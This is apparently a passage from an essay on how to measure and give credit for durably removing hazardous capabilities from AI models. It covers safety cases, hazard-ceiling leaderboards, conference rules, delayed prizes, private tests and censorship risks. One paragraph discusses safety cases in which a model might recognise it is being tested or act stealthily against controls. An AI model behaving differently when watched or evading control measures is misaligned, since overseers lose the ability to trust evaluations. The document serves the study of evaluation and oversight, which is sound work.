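Safety cases give developers a more formal way to make these claims. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use; engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long relied on them. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies and sorted the claims they found. They call a claim "capability-limited" if safety depends on something the system can't do. Such a claim is control-based if the limit comes from outside the model, as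 when an agent has no internet connection, and intrinsic if the limit is that the model itself lacks the knowledge or will reliably refuse. These two types roughly match access limits and removal, except that trained refusals count as intrinsic.

According to Lee and colleagues, capability-limited claims need either an inspection of the mechanism or adversarial testing. One of their examples of an intrinsic claim is that a system "cannot retrieve or deduce information outside the approved knowledge base". Filtering could support the claim about retrieval but hardly the one about deduction, since capable models can sometimes infer facts that their developers left out.

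A claim based on the containment measure would be more modest. For example, a developer could say that no tester had raised the model above 35 on a private virology test after 300 million tokens of retraining on published papers. Other people could check this claim and disprove it if it were false. It also includes a threshold and the source of the evidence, which Lee and colleagues found were often missing. At most a tenth of the studies they reviewed connected the claims to monitoring after release, which would be difficult for an open-weight developer in any case.

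Some safety researchers would prefer not to rely on what a model cannot do. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) revises a safety case inherited from Google DeepMind and lists the unresolved objections to it. These include that the tests of whether a model can act stealthily are deliberately less realistic than real use, that a model might recognise that it is being tested, and that two seemingly separate claims rest on the same kind of test. Many of the objections would defeat an argument from inability alone, but the revised case can withstand them because it relies mainly on controls around the model. According to the paper, there is also a strong case for dropping the inability argument and relying on the controls, though only a company that runs its own model can do this.

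Public tests may also teach the hazard, and developers can train against them. Testers can reduce both risks by publishing a harmless practice set and keeping the real questions private. If a removal lowers the hazard score from 80 to 30 on public questions but only from 80 to 55 on private ones, containment is 0.91 on the public set and 0.45 on the private set. The gap suggests that the developer suppressed answers to the public questions more than the underlying hazardous ability.

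### Rankings with a hazard ceiling

Composite scores give no points for removing a hazardous capability and may take some away. Leaderboard operators could change this by listing only models that stay below a hazard-score ceiling after testers have spent a stated budget, and ranking those models by ordinary performance. Suppose the ceiling is 40. Model A scores 80 on legitimate tasks and 62 on the hazard test, while model B scores 76 and 34. A would rank higher on an ordinary leaderboard, but only B would appear on this one, so A's developer has a reason to give up a few points on legitimate tasks to get A listed.

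The organisers of the SemEval unlearning contest applied the same idea in reverse when they disqualified a team whose model had lost too much general knowledge. Artificial Analysis would be an obvious choice to run the new leaderboard, since it already publishes both a general index and an index of refusals. But it would need hazard scores from a body that can hold dangerous tests, such as the UK's AISI. To be fair to developers that rely on access limits, testers could examine closed models through the service customers use, with safeguards on, and open-weight models after retraining.

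Developers would look for ways around the ceiling, such as submitting a special version of the model. In April 2025 Meta reached second place on LMArena with an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one it released. Testers can prevent this by downloading the published weights or using an ordinary customer account. Rankings based on users' votes have further weaknesses, as the subtitle of *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) indicates, so votes shouldn't decide who meets the ceiling. Developers would also probably stop removing an ability as soon as the score reached 39, much as most teams in the SemEval contest stayed just above the minimum for general knowledge.

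Users could have some say in what counts as good performance below the ceiling. Jung and colleagues built an interface in which people pick the kinds of prompt that matter to them and see how the ranking changes, and tried it with ten practitioners. A hospital and a software company could use such an interface to set different weights. The operator would still have to set the ceiling, because most of the people at risk from a weapon are not the model's customers.

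The larger weakness is that a developer can ignore the list and advertise its position on another. A ceiling would matter only if governments or large customers required it when they bought or funded models.

### Rules for papers that claim containment

Conferences could act sooner, because programme committees already set conditions for papers. NeurIPS or ICML might ask authors who claim to have removed an ability to

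- define the ability and the score that would count as restoring it,
- state the largest budget they tested and what data the attacker had,
- put as much effort into eliciting the ability after the removal as before it,
- report the nearest legitimate subjects separately, and
- let a team that did not develop the method attack it.

Much of this has precedents. Hong and colleagues judge non-transfer methods separately on how well they preserve performance in the permitted domain, how far they reduce it in the blocked domain, and how well they withstand retraining on data from either. The NeurIPS checklist shows that a conference can make every author answer the same questions, but the answers easily become boilerplate.

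An outside attack is the most valuable condition and requires the most resources. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers on tamper resistance often report methods surviving thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. When other teams attacked, the best methods lasted several hundred steps. People who want their own method to work may stop looking for weaknesses too early, even if they are honest.

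Authors could still satisfy these rules with a weak attack, a tiny budget or a definition so narrow that almost any model would pass. Reviewers can catch some of this if the conference sets a standard minimum budget for each size of model. The minimum would need revising every year. Laboratories with little computing power would need help to meet it, because otherwise the rules would leave containment research to the companies that build the models.

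### Prizes that wait, and credit for breaking things

Most prizes reward a result on the day it is judged, so they don't test whether a restriction lasts. A funder could instead announce a provisional winner, publish the model and pay only if nobody restores the restricted ability within the stated budget over the next year. If the prize is 100,000 dollars, a method with a 10 per cent chance of surviving the year has an expected value of 10,000 dollars to its inventor, and one with an 80 per cent chance has an expected value of 80,000. If the funder paid on the day of judging, both methods would earn the full amount.

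InstaHide, a method for scrambling private images so that others could train models on them, took second place in the Bell Labs Prize in 2020. Its inventors called it private without defining what that meant, so nobody could say exactly what would count as breaking it. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) quotes the security researcher Nicholas Carlini's complaint that InstaHide "does not make falsifiable claims". To avoid this problem, a prize for containment would have to publish the domain, the budget and the failing score before anyone entered.

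Cryptography has a better precedent. Before the US standards agency NIST adopted any encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers, it spent years inviting everyone to attack the candidates. One of them, SIKE, survived for nearly five years after submission. In 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it in about an hour on a single processor core, so an early prize for SIKE would have rewarded a method that didn't work.

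This schedule is too slow for AI, because a model may be out of date before five years of testing end. A compromise would be to pay in stages, for instance after three months and after a year. Entrants could cheat by persuading a friend who had found a weakness to keep quiet until the payment, so the organisers would have to pay attackers enough to make reporting more attractive than silence. But if the reward were too large, an entrant could plant a weakness and have someone else collect it.

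Researchers who try to break capability restrictions need academic credit too, and some is becoming available. NeurIPS has made the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge an official track in 2026, though its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes this as an experiment. In *MLRC 2026*, the organisers promise that a careful failure to reproduce a result will count as much as a confirmation. A paper showing that a "removed" ability came back within the claimed budget should fit this track well.

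Schaeffer and colleagues want conferences to go further by creating a separate track for refutations and permanently linking each refuted paper to its critique. They argue that reviewers are often indifferent to the paper being criticised, or connected with its authors. Their evidence is mostly anecdotal. In one case, a critique in the online journal Distill received 2 per cent as many citations as the paper it criticised. In another, a researcher discovered that a new training method had beaten a badly tuned alternative, but posted this only on social media because a formal paper would bring no reward.

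Such a track could attract trivial complaints, and critics also make mistakes. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a team that refuted a defence against adversarial images and later had to revise its claims because of errors in its own experiments. They would require critiques to address something substantial and would let the original authors respond. Refutations of containment would need two more rules. The attacker must stay within the budget stated in the original claim, since the claim doesn't cover attacks with larger budgets. The full recipe should go first to the developer and a trusted body, because a working method for restoring weapons knowledge is itself hazardous.

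### Private tests and withheld work

Several of these schemes depend on somebody holding tests that the public can't see. Lee and colleagues sketch two institutions that could help. A validator, run by a government or an accredited third party, would check developers' safety cases, and a registry would store the approved versions so that others could compare them and trace changes. AISI and its American counterpart already test models before and after release, and selected developers have access to the Virology Capabilities Test's questions. Researchers still need a way to get public credit for these private results, such as a signed statement of containment and retained utility that they could cite in a paper or a job application.

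GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* treats evaluation before deployment as a safeguard in itself, because the results inform decisions about whether and how to release a model. In September 2026, GovAI also published a proposal for embedded assessments, which can examine internal systems and practices that outsiders never see. But assessors who depend on a company for access may hesitate to embarrass it, so they shouldn't also decide who gets credit.

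Developers can learn from a private test without seeing its questions. Suppose a company submits 20 slightly different versions of a model, all equally hazardous, to a test of 300 questions. If chance affects each score independently, the lowest-scoring version will score about five points below the average, and the company can publish that version. Testers should therefore limit the number of submissions, report all of them and use fresh questions for the final score.

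Researchers also need recognition for work that they hold back altogether, and a recent case in biology shows that a leading journal will give it. In 2025 Microsoft researchers and their partners published a paper in *Science* on how AI tools can redesign dangerous proteins to get past the screening software of companies that make DNA. The paper leaves out the hazardous data and software. Qualified researchers can apply for them to IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, and Microsoft funded the service with an endowment. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, this was the first time, to the company's knowledge, that a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access for hazardous information. The researchers got a paper in *Science* and outsiders can still check the work, which is better than what NeurIPS now offers people who make a dangerous test.

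Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, propose something similar for the tools themselves. Providers would decide how thoroughly to verify users based on the tool's risk and the kind of access requested, while trying to keep access fair for legitimate researchers. A conference could use such tiers for datasets instead of inventing its own.

Secrecy is easy to abuse. A company may call a model too dangerous to release because that sounds impressive, and a researcher may withhold data because the results are weak. Priority is easier to establish than quality, because an author can publish the SHA-256 fingerprint of a secret document and later prove that the document existed on that date. The fingerprint doesn't show whether the work is good, so a journal would still need cleared reviewers to read it. A date for reconsidering the secrecy would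 also help, since some information is no longer worth hiding once others have published it.

### Could the same methods silence legitimate speech?

The containment measure would work just as well with questions about the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989 in place of its virology questions. A model that could no longer answer them but remained good at everything else would score highly. In *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that censors and propagandists can use methods for making models safe in this way, and that some governments and companies already do. The paper won an Outstanding Position Paper Award at ICML, according to LMU's *ICML 2026*, so criticism of containment can evidently earn credit too.

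Chinese companies reportedly filter training data with lists of politically sensitive keywords. China's internet regulator reportedly also requires a set of 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Western models trained on censored Chinese text also give censored answers in Chinese. Private owners can interfere too, as when Elon Musk's company changed the hidden instructions of its chatbot Grok to bring its answers closer to his views.

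The objection is harder to answer when removals are durable. People can often get around a refusal with a clever prompt, and Ball and Hackemann describe a view, which they don't adopt, that such tricks are a safeguard for freedom. They note that filtering the training data changes a model most deeply. A prize for removals that survive retraining would therefore reward people for improving the form of censorship that citizens would find hardest to undo.

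Still, this is more a reason to restrict what earns credit than to abandon the work. Censors don't need the most durable methods to control a chatbot they run themselves, since keyword filters and hidden instructions are easy to add and already work. But someone planning a biological attack gains a great deal if there is no durable way to restrict open-weight models. Ball and Hackemann themselves oppose ending alignment research, because models without safeguards would help criminals and terrorists.

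They count a use of these methods as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, including access to information, or serves a few powerful actors at the expense of everyone else. By this definition, it is fairly clearly acceptable to restrict detailed instructions for growing a dangerous virus, while restricting the history of a massacre would be misuse. Other cases are harder to classify. A journalist may need to understand a weapons programme to criticise it, and a government could describe reports about flaws in its own surveillance software as a hacking hazard.

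Credit rules could reflect this distinction if organisers accepted claims only for a short, public list of hazards, agreed by people from several countries and fields, and published the reasons for each entry. Organisers would also include questions about politics, history and public health in the legitimate tasks and score them separately. If a developer removed the history of 1989 along with the virology, readers would then see the loss in retained utility. Ball and Hackemann call for such benchmarks of suppressed information, covering more countries and topics than existing ones, and these would be well suited to comparing scores before and after a removal.

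Evaluators want to keep hazard questions and filter lists secret so that nobody can learn from them, but a censor would also want to keep them secret, for other reasons. In LMU's *The other side of AI safety* (2026), Ball says users should be able to understand what a system withholds. Users can know the subjects without seeing the questions, but someone independent has to read the full list and confirm that it contains only those subjects. Ball and Hackemann suggest giving such material at least to independent auditors. Auditors appointed by the government that wrote the list would be no use. This is one reason to have several auditing bodies in different countries and, as Ball and Hackemann also recommend, a choice of models from competing developers.

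None of this would stop a state from using published methods on its own models and giving out its own prizes. Researchers who make removal more durable have to accept that some censors will benefit. This is easier to justify for a method that works only on narrow technical knowledge than for one that can erase any subject its user names, so a conference could reasonably ask authors which kind they have built.
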